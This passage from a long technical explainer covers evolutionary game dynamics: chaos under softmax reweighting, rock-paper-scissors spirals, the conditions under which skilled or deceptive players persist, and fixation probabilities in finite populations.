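Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, found cycles and chaos with the same formula at a step of 1 by raising the payoffs instead. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. Most studies keep T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, and the population always settles in that range. When T = S and each strategy does better when rare, a two-step cycle appears once T and S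 exceed 4.56, and larger values lead to chaos. For some other payoffs, the formula produces impossible population shares, below zero or above one.

### What chaos means here

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos. A rule is chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starting shares such that any two populations starting from different shares in the set come arbitrarily close to each other infinitely often, and also move apart again infinitely often. For a rule that acts on a single share, a cycle that repeats every three rounds implies chaos and cycles of every other length.

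A three-round cycle must exist if some starting share rises in the first round but is below its starting level after the third. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 1 and C = 4, exponential reweighting with β = 10 takes the Hawk share from 5% to 74.2%, then to 0.015%, then to 2.2%. The rule therefore has a three-round cycle at β = 10, which makes it chaotic.

The population in this example soon settles into a six-round cycle, however, with Hawks at 5.2%, 74.2%, 0.02%, 2.2%, 68.3% and 0.04%. Li-Yorke chaos guarantees that erratic paths exist, but a typical run can still end in a regular pattern.

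Chaos requires a higher β the closer x* is to one half. For x* = 45%, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found that three-step cycles first appeared under exponential reweighting at a step size of about 55.5, nearly seven times the stability limit. Under pairwise imitation, they first appeared at 12.5.

Forgetting makes the swings more regular. Bielawski and colleagues proved that when β is very high, nearly all starting mixtures lead to a two-step cycle if x* is between λ/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ). Outside that range the rule is chaotic. The range is 47.4% to 52.6% for λ = 0.9 and one third to two thirds for λ = 0.5. With logit reweighting (λ = 0), the range covers every mixture, so the population can alternate between two states but never becomes chaotic.

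### The long-run average

Exponential reweighting keeps one regularity even in chaos. Each round changes the log odds by βB(x* − x), so adding up T rounds and rearranging gives:

average share = x* − (total change in log odds) / (βBT)

If the share stays away from 0 and 1, the log odds stay within fixed bounds, and the last term shrinks to zero as T grows. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the share does stay away from 0 and 1 when there are two strategies and a stable mixture, so its long-run average is exactly x*. In the example with β = 10, the Hawk share stays between 0.0016% and 74.2%, and after 100 rounds its average is within about 0.6 percentage points of 25%. The six shares in the cycle also average 25%.

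Because payoffs are linear in x, each strategy's average payoff over time equals its payoff at x*. With V = 2, C = 4 and β = 5, a player who always plays Hawk and one who always plays Dove both earn 0.5 on average.

The population as a whole earns less than it would if it settled, because each strategy is common in the rounds when it earns less than the other. The average payoff is lower than at x* by B times the variance of the share, which here is 2 × 0.126. Players therefore earn 0.25 on average, half of what they would earn if the population settled. For two identical roads, Chotibut and colleagues showed that the average cost approaches twice the optimum as traffic grows.

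The share of Hawks in any particular round can also be far from the average. Depending on when it stops in the six-round cycle, a tournament could end with 74% Hawks or almost none. In a population of 1,000, a share of 0.02% is less than one player, so Hawks would probably die out.

Under logit reweighting, the long-run average share of Hawks need not match the share at which Hawks and Doves earn equal payoffs, because the rule doesn't add up payoffs over time. With V = 1, C = 4 and β = 10, the population alternates between almost no Hawks and 99.3% Hawks. The average is 49.7%, nearly twice the equal-payoff share of 25%.

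### Rock-paper-scissors and other zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that when both players in such a game use exponential reweighting, their choices move away from an equilibrium that uses every strategy and towards the edge, where at least one strategy is nearly absent. The result also holds when the players use different step sizes or when the steps shrink over time. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the result for constant steps.

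These theorems concern two separate players, but they also cover a single population playing a symmetric game, since two players who start with the same shares and use the same rule always stay identical. For rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the argument is short. Let P again be the product of the three shares. One round of exponential reweighting changes its logarithm by:

β × (sum of the three payoffs) − 3 ln(Σ x_j exp(βu_j))

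The three payoffs sum to zero, so the first term disappears. The population's average payoff is also zero, and the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of exp(βu_j) is at least exp(0) = 1, and it is greater than 1 unless all three payoffs are equal. So P falls every round, for any positive β, unless the population starts at exactly one third each. P can't level off above zero, because the shares would then stay in a region where each round lowers ln P by at least some fixed amount.

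The replicator equation, by contrast, keeps P constant in this game. Exponential reweighting with β = 1 gives these successive peaks from a start of 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors:

| Round | Most common strategy | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Paper | 62% |
| 8 | Scissors | 76% |
| 13 | Rock | 87% |
| 20 | Paper | 93% |
| 27 | Scissors | 97% |

Lowering β slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. Near the centre, a circuit with β = 1 takes 12 rounds and ends 5.6 times as far from the centre as it began. With β = 0.1, a circuit takes 109 rounds and ends 20% further out than it began.

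If a loss subtracts less from a strategy's score than a win adds, the population spirals in towards one third of each strategy under the replicator equation, and also under exponential reweighting if β is small enough. When a loss subtracts half as much as a win adds, exponential reweighting makes the population spiral away from that mix if β is above 0.86. An organiser could therefore see coexistence or a series of apparent takeovers in the same game, depending on β.

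The takeovers don't last. Cheung showed that with small enough steps, at least two of the players' strategy probabilities become arbitrarily small and recover, infinitely often. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, proved that every starting point, even one close to the equilibrium, has others nearby from which each player eventually puts almost all their weight on one strategy. This theorem is about pairs of starting points, one for each player, and may not cover cases where both players start alike, so it doesn't directly apply to one population. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the result on drift toward the edge of the strategy space to a version of the rule with random play.

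Rounding in a computer simulation can make a temporary takeover permanent. If Scissors becomes so rare that the program rounds its share to zero, exponential reweighting can't bring it back, and Paper then takes over because nothing left beats it. Storing the logarithms of the shares avoids this. Smaller rounding errors also matter because tiny differences in accumulated payoffs grow exponentially in zero-sum games, as Cheung and Piliouras showed.

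The earlier argument about averages doesn't apply directly here, because the shares don't stay away from zero. Cheung noted that it was unclear whether average shares approach the equilibrium when the step is fixed. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that they do in rock-paper-scissors games for gradient descent, the projection rule described earlier. The result holds for almost all starting points if both players start with the same shares and the step is large enough. It doesn't cover exponential reweighting.

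The run above suggests that exponential reweighting behaves similarly. Over the last three peaks, ln P fell by about 1.4 from one peak to the next, so the rarest strategy takes only a little longer to recover each time. If that continues, each period of near-takeover becomes a smaller fraction of the history, and the average shares approach one third each.

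## When does a skilled minority persist?

Skilled players can take over even though they win points only from naive players. Let *x* be the share of skilled players. A skilled player wins *a* points from a naive one, who loses the same amount. Two players of the same kind earn 0 against each other. Each skilled player also has *c* points deducted per match.

- Skilled players earn a(1 − x) − c.
- Naive players earn −ax.

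Suppose a skilled player gains a against a naive one, who loses a, and being skilled subtracts c from a player's payoff in every match. Skilled players then earn a − c more than naive players on average, whatever their share of the population. As skill spreads, skilled players meet fewer naive opponents and naive players meet more skilled ones, so both average payoffs fall by the same amount. With a = 2 and c = 1, skilled players earn 0.8 and naive ones −0.2 when 10% of the population is skilled. When 90% is skilled, they earn −0.8 and −1.8. Skilled players are one point ahead in both cases, so they take over under exponential reweighting, and everyone ends up earning −1 because there are no naive players left to exploit. With c = 3, skilled players are one point behind at every share and die out.

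In every zero-sum contest between two strategies, skill's lead stays the same as skill spreads, even if one strategy has a cost. The two can settle into a lasting mixture only if that lead shrinks as skill spreads.

### The general condition

The losses can also differ. A skilled player still wins a from a naive one, but the naive player loses b, and two skilled players lose d each when they meet, perhaps because they fight harder. Two naive players still earn 0, which only sets the zero point of the scores and makes no difference under the softmax rules or the replicator equation. A negative b or d means that the player gains.

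- Skilled players earn a(1 − x) − dx − c.
- Naive players earn −bx.
- The skilled lead is (a − c) − (a + d − b)x.

As in any game with two strategies, a stable mixture requires skill to be ahead when rare and behind when common. The first condition is c < a. The second is d > b − c, which means that in a population of skilled players, a naive player's loss of b is smaller than the d + c that everyone else loses. The lead is then zero at:

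x* = (a − c) / (a + d − b)

| a | b | d | c | Lead when rare | Lead when common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | stable mixture at 25% skilled |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | skill takes over |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −5 | skill dies out |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | tipping point at 50% skilled |

In the first row, a skilled player gains 2 points from every naive opponent, who loses 1. Yet skilled players make up only a quarter of the population, and at that share everyone earns −0.25, compared with 0 in a wholly naive population. In the last row, a skilled player gives up more points for its skill than it wins from a naive opponent, but the skill also protects it against other skilled players, so being skilled is an advantage only when many others already are.

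The skilled share also depends on how much the naive players lose. If b rises from 1 to 3 in the first row, the skilled share rises from 25% to 50%, although skilled players win no more than before. Raising the cost from 1 to 1.5 instead cuts the share from 25% to 12.5%.

The reweighting rule and β determine whether a population reaches the mixture. In the first row's game, by the stability limits in the previous section, exponential reweighting settles when β is below about 2.67, and logit reweighting settles when β is below about 1.07.

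| Rule | β | Skilled share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 25% |
| Exponential | 3 | alternates between 9.8% and 40.2% |
| Logit | 1 | 37.6% |
| Logit | 2 | alternates between 0.7% and 87.5% |

As in the Hawk-Dove game, the exponential cycle still averages the equal-payoff share, here 25%, and the logit share lies closer to one half.

### Persistence without a balance of payoffs

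Under logit reweighting no strategy on the list dies out, so skilled players can persist even when they earn less than naive ones. In the zero-sum contest with a = 2 and c = 3, skilled players earn one point less than naive players in every round, yet they hold 26.9% of the population with β = 1 and 0.7% with β = 5. In a stable mixture under exponential reweighting, both kinds earn the same, so a persistent payoff gap is a sign that something other than falling returns is keeping one of them in the population.

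A steady inflow of naive players can also prevent a takeover. Suppose that after each round of exponential reweighting, a random fraction m of the population leaves and naive newcomers replace it. In the zero-sum contest, reweighting multiplies the odds of skill by G = exp(β(a − c)), and the replacement then multiplies its share by 1 − m. The share stops changing at:

x = ((1 − m)G − 1) / (G − 1)

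With a = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, an inflow of naive players equal to 5% of the population per round leaves 47.5% of the population skilled, and an inflow of 7% leaves 26.4%. Above 9.5%, skill dies out, even though skilled players earn a point more than naive ones in every round. The inflow matters much less under strong selection. With β = 1, newcomers would have to replace half the population every round to hold skill down to 21%. If skilled players earn less than naive ones, the inflow can't keep skill from dying out, because it only adds naive players.

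The last possibility is that players don't meet at random. Suppose a player meets someone of the same kind with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. In the zero-sum contest, the skilled lead becomes (1 − r)a − c. This is smaller than under random meeting, but it still doesn't depend on the share of skilled players, so there is still no stable mixture. For a = 2 and c = 1, skilled players take over if r is below one half and die out if r is above it.

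In the game with a 25% mixture, however, the equilibrium depends on how players are matched. With r = 10%, skilled players waste more of their matches on each other, and their share falls to 13.9%. At r = 20% they disappear. With r = −10%, they meet one another less often than chance and settle at a higher share, 34.1% of the population, while only 27.5% of their opponents are skilled.

Matching can even determine which mistakes survive. He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, studied populations in which some people hold a correct theory of their situation and others a mistaken one. In their main example, competing firms are paired, and each firm receives a private signal about demand and chooses how much to produce. Some firms misjudge how strongly their signal is correlated with their rival's, which distorts what they learn about the market from prices.

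When firms meet at random, those that overestimate the match earn more than firms with the correct theory, because their error makes them compete more aggressively and their rivals adjust. When firms meet only their own kind, those that underestimate the match do better, because they compete less. Both results reverse if firms know in advance how prices respond to supply, so whether an error survives depends on what else firms have to learn.

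He and Libgober also found cases in which each of two theories does better when most people hold it, which creates a tipping point instead of coexistence. When a person's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, a mistaken theory generally can't earn more than a correct one in the long run.

### Costly forecasters in a market

The best-known model of skill and cost under softmax comes from an economics paper, Brock and Hommes's *A Rational Route to Randomness* (1997). Producers choose between two ways of predicting a price. Naive producers assume the last price will continue. Rational producers pay a cost to predict the next price exactly, which requires knowing how many others are naive. Each period, the shares using the two methods are the softmax of their latest profits, which is logit reweighting.

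The market is for a crop that takes one period to grow. If the last price was high, naive producers all grow a lot, the price collapses, and next time they grow too little. In an example that Hommes (2005) gives in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, supply rises by 1.35 for every point of expected price, and demand falls by 0.5 for every point of actual price. With only naive producers, each deviation from the steady price is 2.7 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. If R is the share of rational producers, the new deviation is:

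new deviation = −(old deviation) × 1.35(1 − R) / (0.5 + 1.35R)

The price settles only if more than 31.5% of producers are rational. Rational producers earn 0.675 × (price change)² more than naive ones, minus the 1 they pay for their forecast. At the steady price, both methods make the same prediction, so rational producers earn 1 less. Softmax still gives them a share of 1/(1 + exp(β)), where β is the strength of selection. This share is above 31.5% only when β is below about 0.78. The steady price is therefore stable under weak selection, because enough producers still buy the forecast even though it gives them no advantage there.

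With stronger selection, the population keeps switching between the two methods. This is what the equations give for β = 5, starting with the price 0.1 above its steady level:

| Round | Deviation from the steady price | Rational share after the round |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.26 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 12.3% |
| 3 | −1.22 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 50.3% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.7% |

While the price is nearly steady, almost nobody pays for the rational forecast. Deviations from the steady price then grow until the forecast is worth buying, and nearly everyone buys it in the same round. This returns the price almost exactly to its steady level, where the forecast is useless again. The tiny remaining deviation takes about six more rounds to grow back to 0.1. Skilled players persist in this market, but as a minority in most rounds and nearly the whole population in others.

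Brock and Hommes proved that the resulting path is chaotic for many values of β. This requires that the rational forecast have a cost and that the market be unstable when every producer uses the naive forecast. If the rational forecast is free, the price settles at every β, with half the producers using each method.

In the limit of infinite β, everyone always picks the method that earned more. The first time everyone turns rational, the price lands exactly on its steady level. From then on everyone is naive and nothing changes. Small random shocks are enough to restart the swings.

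Logit reweighting helps keep the rational forecast in use by giving every strategy a minimum share, but the forecast can also survive without that floor. *Replicator dynamics in a Cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch and McGough, 2006) uses the same market with a form of the replicator dynamics. At the steady price, the rational share is zero under these dynamics, but the rational forecast doesn't disappear over time because a naive population keeps pushing the price away from that level. Branch and McGough also found irregular swings in simulations. In an earlier model by Sethi and Franke, costly optimisers survived only if random shocks kept disturbing the economy. The crop market result shows that such disturbances can also arise within the market itself.

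Forecasters can also settle at a steady share when conditions change gradually. Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*, modelled people who use a shared resource, such as a fishery, in ways that do it either a lot of harm or a little. Heavy use degrades the resource, and this changes which choice has the higher payoff, so a population that looks only at current payoffs can cycle forever. Forecasters project the resource's current trend forward and consider the expected payoffs when choosing. Forecasting lowers their payoff by a fixed amount, and only current payoffs determine whether people take it up.

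Forecasters spread when they are rare, because they switch to the right choice sooner. But as they spread, the cycles get smaller and there is less to forecast. They rarely take over, and forecasters and non-forecasters can coexist stably. Forecasters also raise the average payoff of both types by making the cycles smaller.

### Levels of reasoning

One kind of skill is predicting what others will do. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, asked whether evolution would produce the highly intelligent players that game theory usually assumes. The population contains "dumb" players, each of whom always uses one fixed strategy, and several levels of smart players. Players at each smart level know the shares and choices of everyone below them and choose a strategy that could be a best reply given that knowledge. Each round, a type's share changes in proportion to the difference between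 its payoff and the average payoff.

Smart players don't take over. If repeated reasoning leaves only one sensible strategy, dumb players who happen to use it do exactly as well as smart ones. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, smart players defect, just like dumb players who always defect. Once the cooperators are gone, the two groups earn the same and keep their relative shares.

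Stahl proved more generally that if the population's overall play converges, every level of smartness present at the start keeps a positive share, including the dumb players. If play doesn't converge, the dumb players' share still returns infinitely often to at least some fixed positive value, provided there is a highest level of smartness.

Smart players in the Prisoner's Dilemma tie with dumb defectors only if thinking carries no payoff penalty. If thinking loses them even 0.01 points per round, their share relative to the defectors halves about every 69 rounds under exponential reweighting with β = 1. Stahl added rising penalties for thinking to the model and concluded that they limit how smart surviving players can be.

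*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) uses a model of reasoning that fits how people play unfamiliar games in experiments. Level 0 players choose each strategy with equal probability. Level 1 players choose the best reply to level 0, and each higher level chooses the best reply to the mixture of all lower levels. The share of players at each level changes according to the replicator equation, and players lose no payoff by reasoning at a higher level.

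Whether level 0 survives depends on the game. In games where players gain by matching, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice, so level 0 dies out and the others keep their relative shares. In Hawk-Dove games, levels coexist. With V = 1 and C = 4, for example, Hawks and Doves earn the same when 25% of the population plays Hawk. Level 0 players play Hawk half the time, and level 1 players best-reply to them by playing Dove. If only these two levels are present, the population settles at half of each, because that makes 25% Hawks and leaves level 1 with no advantage over level 0.

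Random players can even form a large majority. Mohlin constructed this game:

| Points to | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The best reply to random play is B, which earns 8 against A. Two B players earn nothing from each other, while a random player earns 1.67 on average against B. In the general condition, a = 4/9, b = 5/9, d = 20/9 and c = 0, so thinkers make up 4/19, or 21%, of a stable mixture of random players and level 1 players. The 21% can also include higher levels, as long as level 1 players are rare enough that B remains the best reply at those levels. Repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies from this game would leave only C, but the thinkers in this mixture all play B.

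Mohlin also considered what happens when players can see how deeply others reason. A higher-level player recognises a lower-level one and plays the best reply to that player's choice, while two players of the same level recognise each other and play a Nash equilibrium. In a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 200 and a bonus of 2, level 1 players claim 196. A level 2 player who meets one claims 195 and earns 197, while the level 1 player earns 193. Two players of the same level each claim and earn only 2.

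Each level therefore does much better against the other than against itself, and in a population of only these two levels, their payoffs are equal when 50.5% of players are level 2. The lower-level player gains from being predictable, because the opponent undercuts a high claim by only one. Mohlin proved that with three levels above 0, all three persist if the range of claims is wide enough.

*Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), the published version, found that low and high levels of reasoning also coexist when players reason from the average of past play. Mohlin did not include a penalty for deeper reasoning, which would favour the lower levels.

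### Deceivers and their costs

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), higher levels always carry a larger fitness penalty. When two players of different levels meet, the higher one sometimes deceives the lower one. A successful deceiver knows the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about the deceiver's own choice. If the deception fails, or if both players have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game those preferences define. Preferences also evolve, so players may come to want something other than points.

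This gives deceivers great power, but they don't form a stable minority in most games. Heller and Mohlin proved that for almost all payoff tables, a stable population has only players of the lowest level, who all play a pair of strategies with the highest possible total payoff. If a population earned a lower total payoff, newcomers who looked and acted like the residents but cooperated better among themselves could invade it.

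Each higher level has a cost and a chance of deceiving a player of the lowest level. The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio of that cost to that chance among the higher levels. In games where players can punish one another, such a population is stable if and only if the effective cost exceeds the largest gain a player can make by departing from the efficient play.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose the only higher level costs 0.5. If a player at that level deceives 20% of the time, the effective cost is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and a deceiver who invades a population of cooperators loses 0.1 on average. If the player deceives 40% of the time, the effective cost is 1.25 and the deceiver gains 0.3 on average. In that case, this game has no stable population.

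Rock-paper-scissors is an exception to the general result. It is a zero-sum game, so every outcome has the same total payoff, and Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population in which several levels coexist. Higher levels win more, but their costs exactly offset the extra winnings. Heller and Mohlin's construction builds on *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence* (Conlisk, 2001), which showed how "tricksters" and "suckers" could coexist when the ability to prey on others is costly.

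Three levels can do this in a zero-sum game, although two can't, by the argument at the start of this section. Suppose a higher-level player always wins 4 points from a lower-level one, and players at levels 0, 1 and 2 have 0, 2 and 5 points deducted from their scores. Level 1 then does better than level 0 in a population of level 0 players, and level 2 does better than level 1 in a population of level 1 players. But in a population of level 0 players, level 2's deduction is larger than its winnings, so level 0 does better. The three levels therefore form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and they all average −3 points when 25% of players are at level 0, 25% at level 1 and 50% at level 2.

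Conlisk found that raising the cost of a level in such a game does not change that level's share. If the cost of level 1 rises from 2 to 2.5, level 1 stays at 25% and the other two levels each end up at 37.5%. The extra cost makes level 1 less attractive, so the shares of its prey and predators shift until they offset it.

A short argument shows why. When every level is in use, each level's winnings minus its cost equal the same number v. So if costs change, the change in each level's winnings equals the change in its cost plus the change in v. Multiply this equation by the change in that level's share, and add up the results for all levels. The winnings add up to zero because, in a zero-sum game, any set of weights earns nothing against itself. The terms with v also add up to zero, because the changes in shares do. What remains is:

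Σ (change in share) × (change in cost) = 0

So if only one level's cost changes, its share stays the same. A higher cost did reduce the skilled share in the 25% mixture earlier in this section, but that mixture doesn't come from a zero-sum game.

But the three levels don't settle at these shares. Even with the costs, the payoff gaps are those of a zero-sum game, so the population circles or spirals outwards, as in rock-paper-scissors. Under exponential reweighting, each level would come close to taking over in turn.

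### Imperfect reasoning and learning

Skill can also be limited by the errors that come with it. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger part of a pot and ends the game, or passes and lets the pot double. A player who expects the other to take at the next step should take now, so, reasoning backwards from the end, the first player should take at once. People in experiments seldom do this.

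This rational strategy competes with one that does no reasoning and passes until the point that would give it the highest payoff. Others reason one or more steps about the opponent and can make an error at each step. The errors are random, optimistic (expecting the game to last longer) or pessimistic.

At an error rate of about 19%, which fits one experiment, the three most common strategies were non-reasoners, one-step reasoners with random errors and one-step optimists. Under the replicator equation, a population of these three settles at 60% optimists and 40% non-reasoners. The rational strategy never spreads. The model has no explicit penalty for reasoning, but each extra step passes on the errors of earlier steps, so deep reasoning is less reliable. At an error rate of about 10%, the optimists can replace the non-reasoners completely.

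Saponara and colleagues also found that the optimists take over when selection is strong, with β of 0.4 or more. Their calculation assumes a finite population where new strategies arrive so rarely that one strategy always makes up the whole population before the next appears. That assumption rules out a lasting mixture, so the result doesn't contradict the 60% to 40% split.

The ability to respond to payoffs can evolve too. In *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025), each player has their own β. Two players repeat a game many times. Occasionally, one of them compares their current choice with the alternative and switches with a probability that depends on the payoff gap and β, so players with a higher β learn better. Average payoffs determine which values of β spread. A higher β does not itself reduce a player's payoff.

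In most Prisoner's Dilemmas, β rises without limit, because players who learn better defect more often and exploit the others. Everyone ends up worse off. Suppose each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. The formula for two players with the same β gives each an average of 0.5 at β = 0, 0.12 at β = 2 and less than 0.01 at β = 5.

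The result differs in the snowdrift game, which is Hawk-Dove with defectors as Hawks and cooperators as Doves. In one such game, a player with β = 5 earned 0.86 against a player with β = 15, who earned 0.52. The less responsive player often keeps defecting when it would be better to give way, so the more responsive one gives way instead. In a simulation by Couto and colleagues, β rose from zero and stopped at 5.58, where neither better nor worse learners could spread.

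In a stag hunt, β rose to 3.01 before the population split in two. One group's β kept rising, while the other's fell until its members chose almost at random. Random choices help because two highly responsive players tend to get stuck on the safe but less rewarding option. An unresponsive player sometimes hunts stag anyway, and a responsive partner follows. Couto and colleagues observed a split only when the less rewarding option was risk dominant. When cooperation was risk dominant, better learners cooperated more and β kept rising.

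Couto and colleagues found the same three outcomes in three-player games, although the advantage of learning badly depends on opponents reacting to it and could weaken in larger groups, where one player has less influence.

### Where skill takes over

An initially rare skill takes over when skilled players do better than naive ones both at the start and once nearly everyone is skilled. This requires c < a and d < b − c, so skilled players must not hurt one another too much. In the zero-sum contest, b = a and d = 0, so both conditions hold whenever c < a.

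Among Mohlin's games, skill most clearly takes over in those where the best reply to any choice is a slightly more cunning one, such as the traveller's dilemma. If players can't see each other's level of reasoning, only those who reason deeply enough to reach the Nash equilibrium survive. With claims from 2 to 200 and a bonus of 2, this takes 195 steps of reasoning from random play. The survivors all claim 2, although two players who both claimed 200 would earn 200 each. Whether skill takes over depends on what players know, since several levels can coexist in the same game when players can see each other's level.

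Even when skilled players take over, the deepest thinkers don't necessarily win. All levels that reach the equilibrium make the same choice and earn the same payoff, so any payoff penalty for deeper reasoning favours the shallowest of them. A simple program that always claims 2 would do just as well without any reasoning.

Stahl's model suggests how skill can avoid this problem. A fixed strategy that happens to be right in one game may be wrong in another, so smart players should have an advantage if the game keeps changing. Stahl replied that simple players could carry a separate rule for every game. With 2 possible moves and 10 games, there are only 1,024 such lists of rules, and using the best one takes no intelligence. But this works only if the games are known in advance. A finite list can't cover endlessly many games separately, although Stahl pointed out that sorting games into a few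 types might work nearly as well.

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) models players who keep meeting situations they haven't seen before. Some can learn what their opponents want and use this to predict what the same opponents will do in a new situation. Less sophisticated players have to start again each time. The learners have a clear advantage, and they keep it even when learning slightly reduces their payoffs.

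## How do chance, noise and small numbers change who survives?

The reweighting formulas allow a strategy's share to be any fraction, so a strategy that always earns more than its rivals always increases its share. But in a tournament with 24 players, a strategy can't have a 0.3% share. Individual players have to keep or change their strategies, usually with some randomness, and chance can eliminate a strategy that the formulas would keep.

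### Copying one player at a time

Biologists often model a finite population with the Moran process. At each step, one player reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player, so the population size stays the same.

Models of imitation often use pairwise copying, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed at every selection strength. A learner compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and adopts the model's strategy with probability:

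1 / (1 + exp(−β × (model's payoff − learner's payoff)))

With β = 1, a learner has a 73% chance of copying a model who scored one point more, and still a 27% chance of copying one who scored one point less. The Moran process gives the same takeover probabilities if each player's fitness is exp(β × payoff). *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014) shows that other fitness formulas also have matching copying rules, but those rules depend on more than the payoff difference.

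Suppose one newcomer joins a population of N players in total, and its strategy always earns d more than the residents' strategy. The number of players using the new strategy changes only when the learner and the model use different strategies. Either one is equally likely to be the learner, so only the copying probabilities matter:

chance of losing a player / chance of gaining one = exp(−βd)

Call this ratio r, and let φ_j be the probability that the new strategy takes over when j players use it. The average of φ after the next step must equal φ now, which means that each increase φ_{j+1} − φ_j is r times the one before. The first increase is φ_1, because φ_0 = 0, and all N increases add up to one, because φ_N = 1. So φ_1 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1)) = 1, and summing the series gives:

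φ_1 = (1 − exp(−βd)) / (1 − exp(−βdN))

The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. When the newcomer has no advantage (d = 0), every player's strategy is equally likely to take over, so the probability is 1/N, or 4.2% for N = 24. With βd = 0.1 and the same N, it rises to 10.5%, so a strictly better strategy still dies out about nine times in ten.

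A larger population doesn't help a single newcomer, whose chance falls slightly, to 9.5%, as N grows. Starting with more players does help:

| Players at the start, out of 24 | Chance of takeover, d = 0 | βd = 0.1 | βd = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 10.5% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 28.5% | 77.7% |
| 6 | 25.0% | 49.6% | 95.0% |
| 12 | 50.0% | 76.9% | 99.8% |

Many tournaments replace all players at once. If the organiser applies exponential reweighting and then draws all 24 players at random from the new shares, the population follows what biologists call the Wright-Fisher process. This case has no exact formula, but a standard approximation replaces βd with 2βd, which gives a single newcomer with βd = 0.1 about an 18% chance of taking over.

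### Tipping points and mixtures

When the payoff gap depends on the shares, the ratio r changes from step to step. Under very weak selection, the chance of takeover depends on a weighted average of the gaps along the way. The gap at j newcomers affects all N − j later increases in φ, so gaps count for more when newcomers are rare. If x is the newcomers' share, the weight is proportional to 1 − x, and the average of x with these weights is 1/3. Because the gap is linear in x, its weighted average is the gap at x = 1/3.

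This is the one-third law. In a large population with weak selection, a newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if its strategy earns more than the residents' when it has one third of the population. In a game with a tipping point, the tipping point must therefore be below one third. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) extends the law to general pairwise copying rules. In a game with a stable mixture, the newcomers' share in the mixture must be above one third. (Traulsen and Hauert put this threshold at two thirds in words, but their formula gives one third.)

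In ten-move matches between tit for tat and Always Defect, the tipping point is a 5.9% share for tit for tat. A single tit for tat player in a population of 24 is below it and would always die out under exponential reweighting. Under pairwise copying with β = 1, that player's strategy takes over the population 12.1% of the time, because a few lucky copies are enough to pass the tipping point. A single defector among 23 tit for tat players takes over about once in 73 million attempts.

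In a larger population, newcomers have to spread further by luck. Among 1,000 players, a single tit for tat player has about a 0.08% chance of taking over, slightly below the 0.1% expected from chance alone, and among 10,000 its chance is practically zero. Nowak (2006), in *Games in Finite Populations*, found that selection often favours tit for tat only at intermediate population sizes. Very small populations are also bad for it, because each opponent it helps is a large part of its competition.

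Chance also ends stable mixtures. In the earlier game that settles at 25% skilled players, suppose 7 of 24 players are skilled, the number at which both kinds earn the same when nobody plays themselves. With β = 1, pairwise copying eliminates the skilled players after about 170 rounds on average, where a round gives each player an average of one chance to copy. With 48 players, 13 of them skilled, it takes about 2,400 rounds. Traulsen and Hauert note that these times grow exponentially with population size and selection strength, and vary widely between runs. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) shows that when selection is weak, a population must be larger to avoid losing one of the strategies before it reaches the mixture.

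### Beating the others instead of earning more

Lowering one opponent's score barely affects the average in a large population, but in a small one it can be worth doing even if it also lowers the player's own score. Nowak gives an example in which selection protects only a strictly dominated strategy from replacement in populations of up to 17, and only the dominant strategy in populations of 22 or more.

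In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) tested this with people. Four players each had 100 units per round, decided how much to invest, and split a prize of 100 in proportion to their investments. Occasionally, a new participant replaced the lowest scorer of the latest round in some groups, or a randomly chosen player in the others.

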